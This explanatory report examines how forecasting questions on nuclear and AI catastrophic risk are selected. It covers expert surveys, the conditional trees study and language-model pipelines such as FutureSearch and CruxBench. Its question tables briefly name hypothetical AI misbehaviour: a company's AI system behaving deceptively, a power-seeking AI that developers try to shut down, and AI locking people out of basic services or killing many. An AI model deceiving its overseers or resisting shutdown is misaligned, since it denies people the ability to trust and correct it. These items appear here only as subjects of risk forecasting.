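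Whoever selects the questions should look at the individual answers first, since a median of no change can hide opposite reactions. About half the experts would raise their forecasts after an accidental detonation, while roughly 15% of participants would lower them because they think the accident would be a wake-up call. Such a question is informative for many people even though the group's median does not change.

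### Dividing questions among respondents

Each participant answered questions on two of four rivalries: China-United States, India-Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula and Russia-NATO. Participants chose the first, and the researchers randomly assigned the second. So many people chose Russia-NATO, including 56 of the 110 experts, that the researchers soon stopped assigning it.

This let the survey cover twice as many rivalries as each participant had to consider. The breadth was useful because participants thought the risk of a catastrophe was spread fairly evenly across several regions. One region they considered, Israel and Iran, had no set of regional questions, although some of the general questions concerned Iran's nuclear programme.

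The drawback was that each regional question got fewer answers. The researchers could analyse 36 experts' reactions to an invasion of Taiwan, compared with 87 to 89 for the general questions about detonations and new nuclear states. If answers are equally spread out, the margin of error is about 55% wider for the Taiwan question.

Regions also became harder to compare. The experts who said an invasion of Taiwan would multiply the risk by 2.3 were not the same group as those who said 1.4 for a conflict between India and Pakistan, so differences between the experts may explain part of the gap. People may choose a rivalry because it worries them. Experts who chose the Korean Peninsula gave it a median 28% chance of being the main cause of any catastrophe, while the others gave it 20%. Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference of this kind for the other three rivalries.

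Random assignment avoids this bias but gives some questions to people who know little about them. The mixed design is a sensible compromise, particularly because everyone also answered the general questions and the ultimate question. An organiser can use those shared answers to check whether one region's respondents were more worried to begin with. To estimate how redundant two questions are, she also needs people who have answered both. If no one forecasts both Taiwan and Kashmir, she cannot tell how much the Kashmir question adds to the Taiwan question.

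If a survey covers many topics with one question each, a mistake in one question can remove a whole topic from the results. The nuclear survey had only one question on changes in democracy, and because of a typographical error, different participants answered different versions of it. The researchers excluded the question, so the results did not cover changes in democracy.

Broad questions should also be put to a wide range of experts. Williams and colleagues asked experts to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. They succeeded in recruiting experts from South Asia, including 15 in Pakistan out of 110 overall. But the survey was only in English, and none of the experts lived in Russia or China, even though several of the most informative questions were about those countries' decisions. The researchers would consider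 translating a future survey and working with organisations in countries that were not represented.

### Spreading questions over months

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel spreads its questions over time. Murphy and colleagues plan to run it for at least three years with five or six questions a month, which makes about 200, more than any expert would answer at once.

The panel's five categories act as loose quotas over the whole project, while each monthly wave has a theme. The first wave, in summer 2025, covered general predictions about AI progress. The second was about science and the third about adoption and social effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth focused on the possibility that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems. That wave also covered company valuations,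 hiring and data centre construction.

Giving each wave a theme probably saves experts some effort, since the reading for one question helps with the next. It also makes each wave narrow, so an expert who misses a month gives no forecasts on that month's topic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the panel's 339 experts responded. Experts also have different news available when they forecast in different waves. If they sound more optimistic about science in August than about jobs in December, an impressive model released in October might partly explain the difference.

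The panel has no separate category for questions about catastrophe. They could appear in the impacts category, which includes AI incidents, or as whole scenarios like the disputed ones in the first wave. An organiser who wanted to use the panel to follow catastrophic risk would have to reserve places for these questions. Otherwise, their share of the total would depend on each month's theme.

### When events overtake a question

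The second wave included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%.

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026, about 14 months after the second wave closed. A 60% forecast for 2040 could still have been good, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. The organisers also asked about earlier dates, and those answers will be better evidence of who foresaw the speed of progress. But the question is no longer useful for future waves, because everyone now knows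 the answer.

A similar question with different wording may stay open for years. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 18 forecasters was August 2035. A question about the prize itself would take longer still, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that at least two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the solution. Strict criteria like these protect against false claims, but they can keep a question officially unresolved after organisers can no longer learn anything from it.

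*AI safety forecasting questions* included a version of the question in 2023 and gave it one star, the lowest rating. The low rating may have been right, because a mathematical proof is a striking sign of capability but need not change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Organisers could check by asking panellists whether the Riemann proof changed their estimates. The same list gave one star to a question about when AI would reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That question was also out of date by July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard.

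Dropping old questions also breaks the series that shows how opinion is changing. Nuclear forecasting has had this problem for decades. Williams and colleagues list earlier surveys in which the median expert gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 (asked in 1997), a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years (2005) and an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2022). The probabilities fall, but the events asked about also become much worse, so it is impossible to tell whether experts grew less worried.

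Comparing answers to the same question over time can mislead if different people answer each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. This may reflect real progress, or just the old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away. If organisers question the same panel each time, they can see whether individuals changed their minds, and eventually which of them responded most sensibly to new evidence.

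Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating old questions in the second year. The Forecasting Research Institute first did so in Wave 8, when it asked again about AI's impact on human society by 2040. Each month includes five or six questions, so repeating all of the first year's questions would leave no room for new ones in the second year.

The best questions to repeat are those that will stay uncertain for a long time. Benchmarks are a poor choice because they have a ceiling. Murphy and colleagues count FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as saturated once AI scores 90%, and 23% of their experts already expected that by 2030. Quantities with no natural maximum, such as annual investment or the length of the tasks AI can complete, stay uncertain for longer. The organisers could similarly have kept the Millennium question uncertain for longer by asking how many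 of the six problems still open in 2025 would be solved with AI's help by 2040.

When organisers have to replace a question, they can link it to its successor by asking both in the same wave, as statisticians do when they replace the goods in a price index. If panellists who gave high answers to the old question also give high answers to the new one, the organisers have some basis for joining the two series. They have to make this comparison while the answer to the old question is still uncertain. If the old question asked whether the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, for example, everyone would give the same answer after a proof, and the comparison would be useless.

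A question with a fixed end date covers less time as that date approaches. Suppose a panellist in 2025 gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and thinks its chance is the same every year until it happens. If it has not happened by 2030, her forecast for 2040 should fall to 46%, even though her view of the risk has not changed. To measure changes of opinion, organisers can ask about "the next 15 years" each time, and keep fixed dates for questions they intend to score.

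The background information can also change. The panel's question about working hours included an estimate that generative AI assisted with about 2% of them in the United States. A later version of the underlying study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. If they repeat the question with the new figure, some experts may raise their forecasts simply because the starting point is higher, but keeping the old figure would mean giving respondents information they know is out of date. They could show the old figure to a random half of the panel and the new one to the rest, to measure how much of any change came from the baseline.

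## How one study cut 75 questions on AI risk to thirteen

The best-documented case of question selection is the conditional trees study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues published their interview script, their 75 candidate questions and the ratings from both rounds, so outsiders can check which questions they kept and whether they chose well. Their ultimate question, defined as in the 2022 tournament, was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

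### Twenty-four interviews

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for a probability of extinction, then asked what could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that would raise this probability the most. The interviewee brainstormed for five to ten minutes, picked the best idea or combination of ideas, and said what their probability of extinction would become if it happened. They then did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The resulting chain of events and forecasts is a simple conditional tree. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the "highest value" questions.

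The researchers had hoped to recruit experts with every combination of high or low risk estimates and fast or slow expected AI progress. Instead, most of the experts they recruited were worried about extinction, and the more worried ones also seemed to expect faster progress. Some early interviews produced less useful material as a result, because a sign of danger in 2050 is little help to someone who expects the decisive events before then. The researchers then began letting people choose their own dates.

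An event qualified only if the interviewee thought it at least 10% likely, but interviewees could assume that the previous event in their tree had already happened. If three events in a row each have a 10% chance given the one before, the chance of all three is only 0.1%. Many experts proposed dramatic, improbable events despite the rule. McCaslin and colleagues think a higher minimum might work better, partly because experts sometimes consider dangerous events likelier than superforecasters do, and partly because people may anchor on 10% when the more informative events are likelier than that.

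The researchers also regret not asking how likely each chosen event was. With that, they could have calculated how informative each idea was to the expert who proposed it. Instead, they later had to ask colleagues to guess what experts would find informative. They would have had to treat the experts' own ratings with some caution, because people competing for $1,000 have a reason to exaggerate.

### Choosing between wordings

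The question writers drafted several versions of each idea and compared them on five criteria:

- how much of the most relevant part of the idea the wording captured
- how efficiently it did so
- which false positives and false negatives were easy to imagine
- how clear-cut and practical it would be to resolve
- how much mental effort it would demand of forecasters

These criteria often conflict. One expert worried that AI systems would take away many people's control over their own lives, for instance by putting them on a blacklist, and that society would respond inadequately. The writers turned this into a question about "administrative disempowerment" with five conditions, any of which would be enough for a "yes" by 2030. One condition is that AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. Another is that they restrict the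 movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months. To help forecasters judge these thresholds, the writers noted that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction.

This version is much clearer than the original idea, but it leaves out the inadequate response. That makes a "yes" more likely and the question easier to judge, but it also allows some false positives. For example, the question could resolve "yes" if a government ordered AI software to block lawful websites for a tenth of its population during three months of protests, even though people were firmly in control of the software. Even without the inadequate response, the criteria are more than 300 words long.

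A question that joins alternatives with "or" can resolve "yes" on much weaker events than its writers intended. The question about deceptive AI can resolve "yes" in three ways. Two involve an incident that triggers an inquiry or causes at least $10,000 of damage. The third requires only that a leading AI company report that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. The study's one-line summary mentions only a costly incident, so a reader who relied on it would picture a rarer event than the criteria describe.

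Ten of the 25 questions about alignment combine different themes, mostly with "and", such as a deadly AI accident followed by political indifference. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions are of this kind, because several weak signs can add up to a strong one. But each condition added with "and" makes a "yes" less likely and gives forecasters more to read.

In the published list of 75 questions, 15 entries have no resolution criteria, three of them because they were too similar to other questions. The screening therefore covered unfinished ideas as well as complete questions.

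### One minute per question

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. They estimated how likely it was to resolve "yes" and what their forecast of extinction would be if it did. The researchers used each forecaster's answers to calculate a rough VOI for each question, then ranked the questions by their median VOI.

In this round, five stand-ins took the place of experts. They were teammates or collaborators with long experience of talking to worried experts. Each stand-in ranked their ten favourite questions for the early, middle and late dates, and gave quick forecasts for only those questions. The researchers combined the rankings by ranked-choice voting. They also calculated how much each question should reduce disagreement (its VOD) between the superforecasters and the stand-ins.

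If the researchers had simply kept the questions with the highest VOI, they could not have checked whether the screen worked. They wanted the final set to include at least one question from each of six categories:

1. high VOI for superforecasters
2. high VOI for experts, as judged by the stand-ins
3. high VOD between the two groups
4. high VOI for both groups
5. a random pick from the questions that both groups had ranked in the bottom half
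6. a popular question from a forecasting platform

The random pick is a control. If careful raters score it highly, the screen has probably rejected other good questions too. The platform question tests whether the exercise produced better questions than those already freely available.

The researchers excluded unfinished questions and ones that closely resembled a higher-ranked question. This left thirteen questions, seven for dates up to 2030 and six for later dates. Eleven came from the interviews, and two were popular questions from Metaculus. In a later survey, the researchers added two interview questions that the screen had rejected and eight more platform questions. They compared the resulting thirteen interview questions with the ten platform questions, so the thirteen in that comparison are not the same as the original thirteen.

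### The careful ratings

In July 2023, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. They were unusually well prepared because they had just taken part in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The researchers also surveyed 11 worried experts from the list of candidates for that project. To save the experts time, the researchers gave each one three or six questions at random, so only four to six experts rated each question.

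The table gives each group's average percentage of maximum VOI.

| Question | Reason for inclusion | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | | | |
| AI locks many people out of voting, travel, bank accounts or other basic services | Highest VOD | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Stand-ins' first choice | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts agree that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and fairly cheap | Superforecasters' first choice | 1.37% | 0.18% |
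| A leading company's AI system behaves deceptively | High VOI for both groups | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| An AI passes a long Turing test | Platform question | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| An AI arms race has no clear winner | Stand-ins' second choice | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| AI systems buy goods and services autonomously | Random pick | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| **By 2040 to 2070** | | | |
| Developers try to shut down an AI system that has sought power | Superforecasters' first choice | 1.59% | 3.00% |
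| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | Stand-ins' second choice | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | Highest VOD | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI takes over an executive's work, or research productivity soars | Stand-ins' first choice | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| Charity, honest government or democracy declines sharply | Random pick | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| An AI outscores most of a group of graduate students in a two-hour exam | Platform question | 0.14% | 4.19% |
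| **Added later** | | | |
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds inadequately (by 2050) | Rejected by the screen | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI becomes involved in controlling nuclear weapons (by 2030) | Rejected by the screen | 0.68% | not asked |

The order is unreliable because the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two questions within either group after correcting for the number of comparisons. They present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn readers not to put much weight on individual scores.

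The experts found the study's questions about later years far more informative than its questions for 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.63% (p = .043). This is a problem for anyone who wants early warnings, because both of the experts' top questions resolve by 2070, when it may be too late to act on the answer.

The experts' favourite question is also badly worded. "No aligned AGI exists" would be true if the world had only dangerous AGI, but also if nobody had built AGI. On average, the experts would raise their forecasts of extinction after a "yes", while the superforecasters would lower theirs, perhaps because they thought it more likely that no AGI existed. Splitting the question in two would show whether the groups disagree about the danger of AGI or about how soon it will arrive.

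Averaging forecasts before calculating VOI can also mislead. The superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment an average chance of 16% and said it would multiply their forecasts of extinction by an average of 13. No one could coherently hold both views, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply a forecast by at most about six. Most of the average multiplier comes from the outlier whose forecast would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Organisers should therefore calculate each person's VOI first and then average the results, as McCaslin and colleagues did.

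To build a tree for the whole group, seven superforecasters later made forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions, on administrative disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking AI. The group's average forecast of extinction started at 0.94%. It would rise to 10.7 times that value if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. One person's forecast of 4.2% contributed about two thirds of the starting average, so the tree mostly shows how that person would react.

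### A warning that might reduce the risk

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred questioned whether a frightening incident should make experts more worried. It would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also push governments and companies to take the danger seriously. He did not think it was obvious which effect would be larger. On average, the experts answered that administrative disempowerment would nearly double the risk.

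The institute replied that too few experts had rated the question to read much into a single number. Experts might also think this kind of harm would provoke too weak a reaction or be particularly hard to recover from. The institute also pointed to the adversarial collaboration, whose worried participants included many of the same people. Those participants had lowered their forecasts when asked about two growing AI disasters, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

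"Warning shots" are too broad a category to treat as a single topic. Two incidents that both sound alarming can move the same people's forecasts in opposite directions, and a high score for one is little guide to the other. An organiser who wants a list of danger signs therefore needs to check the direction of each change, which VOI does not measure.

### How well the quick screen worked

The one-minute ratings could identify some of the least informative questions, such as those about an arms race and autonomous purchasing, which superforecasters scored very low in both rounds. But they were poor at ranking the better questions for 2030, where the same person's quick and careful ratings were almost uncorrelated.

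A quick screen can miss an informative question, as the one about deep learning revenue shows. In the quick round, every superforecaster's answers gave it a score of zero. When the same group had 20 minutes to think, it ranked as their second most informative question for 2030. It reached the final set only because the stand-ins had ranked it first, so it helped to select questions in more than one way.

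The screen also rejected a question about an AI killing more than a million people, which later received the highest superforecaster score of any question. Its mean score in the quick round was 6.8%, higher than that of any later-dated question in the careful survey. But one person's answers produced most of that mean, and the researchers were ranking by the median, which is probably why the question was rejected. When they added it to the later survey, they reported the mean, and it ranked first, again because of one person. Because the choice of mean or median can change a question's rank this much, organisers should make it before they see the answers and use the same measure in both rounds.

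The stand-ins predicted the experts' scores less well than the researchers had hoped. For questions resolving in 2030, their rankings had a strong negative correlation with those scores, though they did moderately well on later questions. McCaslin and colleagues concede that the method "may have been substantially flawed". Guessing what other people would find informative is hard because it requires predicting how likely they think an event is and how they would react to it. One-minute answers from even a few real experts might have been a better guide, although experts are busier and harder to recruit.

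The experts found one of the randomly picked questions, on autonomous purchasing, the second most informative of the seven questions for 2030, although both the superforecasters and the stand-ins had placed it in the bottom half. The researchers infer that these experts might have found many of the rejected questions more informative than the ones that were kept.

This is plausible, but one random pick is weak evidence. If the screen had been useless, a random question would have had a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of finishing first or second. If a good screen reduced that chance to 10%, the result would favour the hypothesis that the screen was useless by only about 3 to 1. Only four experts rated the question, and the other random pick finished last among the later questions. Three or four random picks for each period would have taken a forecaster about 20 minutes each and given a much better estimate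 of what the screen discarded.

### The ninefold advantage

McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 questions with ten from forecasting platforms, using only the superforecasters' ratings. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the study's were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those resolving later, the study's were 11 times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Two popular platform questions, about AI-made films and a language model beating a top chess player, scored 0.00%.

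Without one unusual person's extreme rating for administrative disempowerment, the study's 2030 questions would still be about six times as informative as the platform questions. The result for the later questions is less robust, because most of the difference comes from the question about a million deaths, which the screen had rejected. The study's other later questions average about 0.6%, compared with about 0.13% for the four platform questions.

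A more serious problem is that the researchers selected the two sets of questions differently. They picked the study's questions mostly for their expected value, largely using quick ratings from the same superforecasters who judged the final contest. They picked the platform questions by how many people had forecast or traded on them, and nobody screened those questions for value. A platform's most popular question is not necessarily its most informative one. A p-value of .025 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but it does not correct for how the questions were selected.

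The screen's weakness partly answers this objection. If one-minute ratings barely predict careful ones, the questions that passed were not much better than the rest of the pool, so the comparison was fairer than it looks. But then the screen contributed little to the result. If the screen did work, it gave the study's questions an advantage that the platform questions lacked.

With the superforecasters, the two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the pool averaged 0.14%, and the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. The study's weaker questions may therefore have been no more informative than popular questions already available online. This suggests that the interviews produced a mixed pool with some very good questions, and that the screen helped to find them despite its errors. Two questions are too few to be confident of this.

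A fairer test would treat both pools alike. The researchers could have forecasters screen all 265 platform questions, which would take each forecaster about four and a half hours at a minute per question, and then compare the best questions from each pool. They could also compare unscreened random samples from both pools, which would isolate the effect of the interviews. In either case, new forecasters should do the final ratings without knowing where each question came from.

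Even if the questions from the interviews beat the platforms' questions in a fair comparison, that would not show that the interviews were necessary. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate search for informative questions could be expected to do better than platforms with other aims. Skilled question writers with the same goal might do just as well without interviews, but the study did not include such a group. However, many experts said that the interview format had made them think in new ways and suggest things they otherwise would not have.

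The comparison also leaves out the experts, who rated only two platform questions. They ranked one, the two-hour exam, third among all 13 questions, ahead of most of the study's own, and the other, the Turing test, last. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts worried about AI risk find platform questions uninformative.

### The cost of the method

McCaslin and colleagues call the amount of labour the process requires a primary limitation. Interviewers had to take detailed notes and fill them in later, writers had to draft and review dozens of questions, and superforecasters had to make hundreds of conditional forecasts between them. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. The researchers think the full process suits only very important topics with plenty of research funding.

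Getting other people to answer the questions is also hard. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus, along with conditional versions. They suspected that complex, technical questions would be less fun and attract fewer forecasters. By January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters, who put the chance at 7.9%. The popular Metaculus questions chosen for the study had attracted hundreds. On Manifold's version, the probability was 34% in December 2025, apparently after trades by only five people. An informative question is of limited use to a policymaker if so few people forecast it that the estimates differ this much.

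The researchers suggest several ways to reduce the work. Interviewers could ask for fewer events, and writers could turn only one or two ideas from each interview into full questions. Dropping the last date would save 10 to 15 minutes per interview. It might also exclude questions like the experts' two favourites, which both resolve by 2070, but an organiser looking for early warnings could accept that. Forecasting platforms could pay users to suggest or screen informative questions, and let visitors sort questions by VOI. Language models could help conduct interviews, combine the answers, and write and filter questions.

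## Language models as writers and filters of questions

Interviewing experts and rating their ideas takes so much labour that McCaslin and colleagues suggested giving some of the work to language models. By 2026, others had automated nearly all of it. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into forecasting questions for $15 to $30 a run, less than a fifth of what the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays one expert for one survey.

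### Why checking is easier than writing

Language models make many of the familiar mistakes when they write questions without anyone checking them. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (2025), Ryan Adler, who leads the question-writing team at the forecasting company Good Judgment, describes giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the same detailed prompt for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia has a veto in the Security Council. Gemini's questions depended on exact casualty figures being available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without saying how to measure them, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended.

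Adler admits that he cares whether AI can do his job, and he does not report how many of the questions were usable. Still, a second reader could have caught most of these flaws. A writer has to find a topic, learn the current situation, choose a source that will still exist at the deadline and anticipate loopholes, all in one draft. A checker can take these requirements one at a time, and some are easy to verify, such as whether a web page shows the number the question needs.

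A mediocre checker can also be good enough when drafts are easy to produce. Suppose one draft in five is good, and the checker passes 60% of the good drafts and 5% of the bad ones. It keeps 16% of all drafts, and three quarters of those are good.

### From 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions

The forecasting company FutureSearch relies on this difference between writing and checking. To test AI forecasters, its researchers needed far more questions than people could write. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) describes the system they built. It uses agents, which are models that can search the web and take several steps on their own.

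1. The researchers collected 2,500 texts to suggest topics: 2,000 news articles and 500 analyses of large American companies' future revenue. Models that had to think of topics unaided tended to repeat themselves.
2. An agent researched each text's subject online and proposed up to seven rough questions. In earlier trials without web research, models asked about events such as a space launch in 2025 that the operator had already postponed to 2026.
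3. Another agent added definitions, dates, background and a source for the answer. Its instructions allowed it to change a threshold to make the outcome more uncertain.
4. Separate agents graded each question on three criteria: whether more research would lead to a better forecast, whether the wording was unambiguous, and whether an agent would be able to find the answer. A question needed the top grade on all three. A fourth agent made a forecast, so that the researchers could remove questions with near-certain answers, but it found so few that they kept them.
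5. Software grouped similar questions, and a model looked for duplicates within each group.

About one in nine draft questions survived filtering. All 1,499 questions were due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. One was whether Iran would give formal notice of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Outside forecasters then rated 149 of the questions that had received top grades from every automated checker. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

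In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question, and one running Claude Opus 4.5 handled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand, averaging 13 minutes each. Checking the full set at that rate would have taken about 325 hours. The expert found two wrong answers and three questions that nobody could resolve because the data did not exist, only one of which the system had detected.

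From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their questions are verifiable and unambiguous, and that the system resolves 4.9% of questions incorrectly. They compare their annulment rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The comparison is weak because the interval includes the Metaculus rate, and because questions that close within three months have less time to develop problems that require annulment.

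The agents were least reliable when they had to establish that an obscure event had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents searched, found no report of it and wrongly concluded that the answer was no. Organisers who ask about laboratory accidents or minor AI incidents would face the same difficulty.

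The researchers sorted the questions into 12 topics. The largest were regulation (22.5%), US government policy (12.6%) and the economy and markets (11.7%). Iran's nuclear programme made up 4.1%. None of the 12 topics was about AI or pandemics, which reflects the news articles the system started from. The researchers name biosecurity and AI development as subjects for future work.

To test for repetition, a model compared 15 random pairs of questions within each topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and 2% as quite similar. This shows that the topics are broad, but random pairing would miss most near-copies. The regulation topic has 337 questions, so even if every question had one near-copy, a random pair would match only once in 336 draws on average.

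### Questions that the filters reject

Bosse and colleagues want questions that test forecasters, so they say a good question should resolve clearly and soon, reward research and judgement, and have an uncertain answer. They treat relevance to decisions as a secondary quality because it depends on who is deciding. In their instructions, they ask for questions to which a reasonable forecaster would assign a probability between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%.

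The most important questions about catastrophic risk fail these tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if it is rapid. In either case, a catastrophe by 2030 is too improbable for the question to pass FutureSearch's filters, and the question about 2100 resolves decades too late.

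An organiser could still use the system to write cruxes but would have to change its instructions, because thresholds near 50% make poor warning signs of an unlikely catastrophe.

Someone choosing questions for a small expert survey loses more than FutureSearch did when a filter discards a good question. FutureSearch needed many sound questions, and each was about as useful as another. A survey with room for five questions needs the best ones, and a strict filter may reject an unusual crux because its wording is merely good.

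One of FutureSearch's experiments does bear on informativeness. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better with the subquestions in 94.4% of repeated random samples. But these forecasts also drew on more research, some of it two days newer, so the subquestions themselves may account for only part of the improvement.

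### Measuring value from market prices

CruxBench, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether models can find informative questions. Its 293 ultimate questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, so the price of a bet on "yes" serves as a forecast. The researchers picked a window of up to 30 days for each question. They gave eight models the same set of up to ten news articles from before the window and asked each model for one crux that would resolve within it. Another model then looked up how and when each crux had resolved. The researchers compared the ultimate question's average price over the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average over the 24 hours after.

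Calculating VOI, the expected reduction in uncertainty, requires the forecast after a "yes", the forecast after a "no" and the probability of each answer. A market shows only the price after the answer that occurred. Dai and colleagues therefore measure the KL divergence between the old and new prices and average it over many cruxes.

For crux A, the earlier question about an AI accident that kills more than 10,000 people, a value estimated from a single observation would be either eight times too high (after a "yes") or five times too low (after a "no"). These errors even out over many cruxes, so the method can score a model's cruxes as a group but cannot find the value of any one crux.

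The fall in entropy has the same average, but it varies more for crux A, at −0.26 bits after a "yes" and +0.04 after a "no". In simulations, the KL version was less noisy in 78 of 121 settings, and the researchers chose it as their main measure.

The choice of method affected the models' ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked last by KL divergence but fourth by entropy, while GPT-5.4 ranked third by KL divergence but sixth by entropy. Since both methods estimate the same quantity, such large changes suggest that 293 cruxes per model are too few to rank the models reliably.

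A crux that nobody can resolve scores zero. Excluding such cruxes would have let a model raise its average by being vague whenever it had no good idea. Suppose half of a model's cruxes are too vague to resolve and the rest average 0.02 bits. The model scores 0.01 bits, but it would score 0.02 if the vague cruxes were excluded. In a sample of 50 unresolvable cruxes, half needed unavailable data, 32% depended on events that nobody reliably records, and 18% depended on events or data outside the window.

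### A narrow margin over random timing

| Source of the crux | Average score in bits | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.010 | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.009 | 93.9% |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | |
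| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | |

The KL divergence is never negative, so every price movement counts as information, whatever caused it. A crux with no bearing on the ultimate question would still score about 0.007 bits if it resolved at a random moment. Claude Opus 4.6 beat that score by 0.009 bits. Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and the researchers did not correct for testing eight models. No model could be expected to reach the figure for the best moment, because the largest price movements often come from surprises.

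A filter for resolvability would not have found the informative cruxes. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote resolvable cruxes more often than GPT-5.4 did, yet it had the lowest score. Checking a crux is easier than writing one when there is a checklist, but nobody has a checklist for informativeness, which even superforecasters had trouble judging quickly.

More capable models wrote better cruxes. Across the eight models, scores had a correlation of 0.90 with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

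The models in the test are no longer the best available. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models will probably score higher, but CruxBench cannot measure by how much, because its windows begin in September 2025 and newer models might have been trained on the outcomes. Dai and colleagues suggest a live version with questions that are still open.

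Two further checks do not depend on price movements. In the first, the researchers told three other models how a crux had resolved and asked them to forecast the ultimate question. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, and cruxes from each of the eight models improved it at least slightly. Cruxes from GPT-5.4 helped less than its place in the table would suggest, perhaps because many of them concerned announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without revealing much about the outcome.

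The second check compares how the cruxes and the ultimate questions resolved. When the ultimate question resolved "yes", 43.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes did too, compared with 32.3% when it resolved "no". For all eight models together, the figures were 32.4% and 29.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. This comparison understates the value of some cruxes, because a "yes" that correctly signals a "no" on the ultimate question counts against the model.

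### Other news and missing news

The content of a crux affects its CruxBench score only by determining when the crux resolves. One ultimate question was whether the Korean pop group NewJeans, then in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The price jumped when news of the group's return broke on November 12. GPT-5.4 had generated a crux about whether the two sides would announce formal talks on restarting group activities. Llama-3.3-70B had generated one only about whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. Both cruxes scored 0.50 bits because the same announcement resolved them.

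The score also reflects anything else that traders learn in those two days. This matters less when researchers average over many unrelated questions and compare the result with random timing. It would matter a great deal for a few dozen cruxes about AI, because a company might release a powerful model, publish its safety tests and face calls for regulation in the same week.

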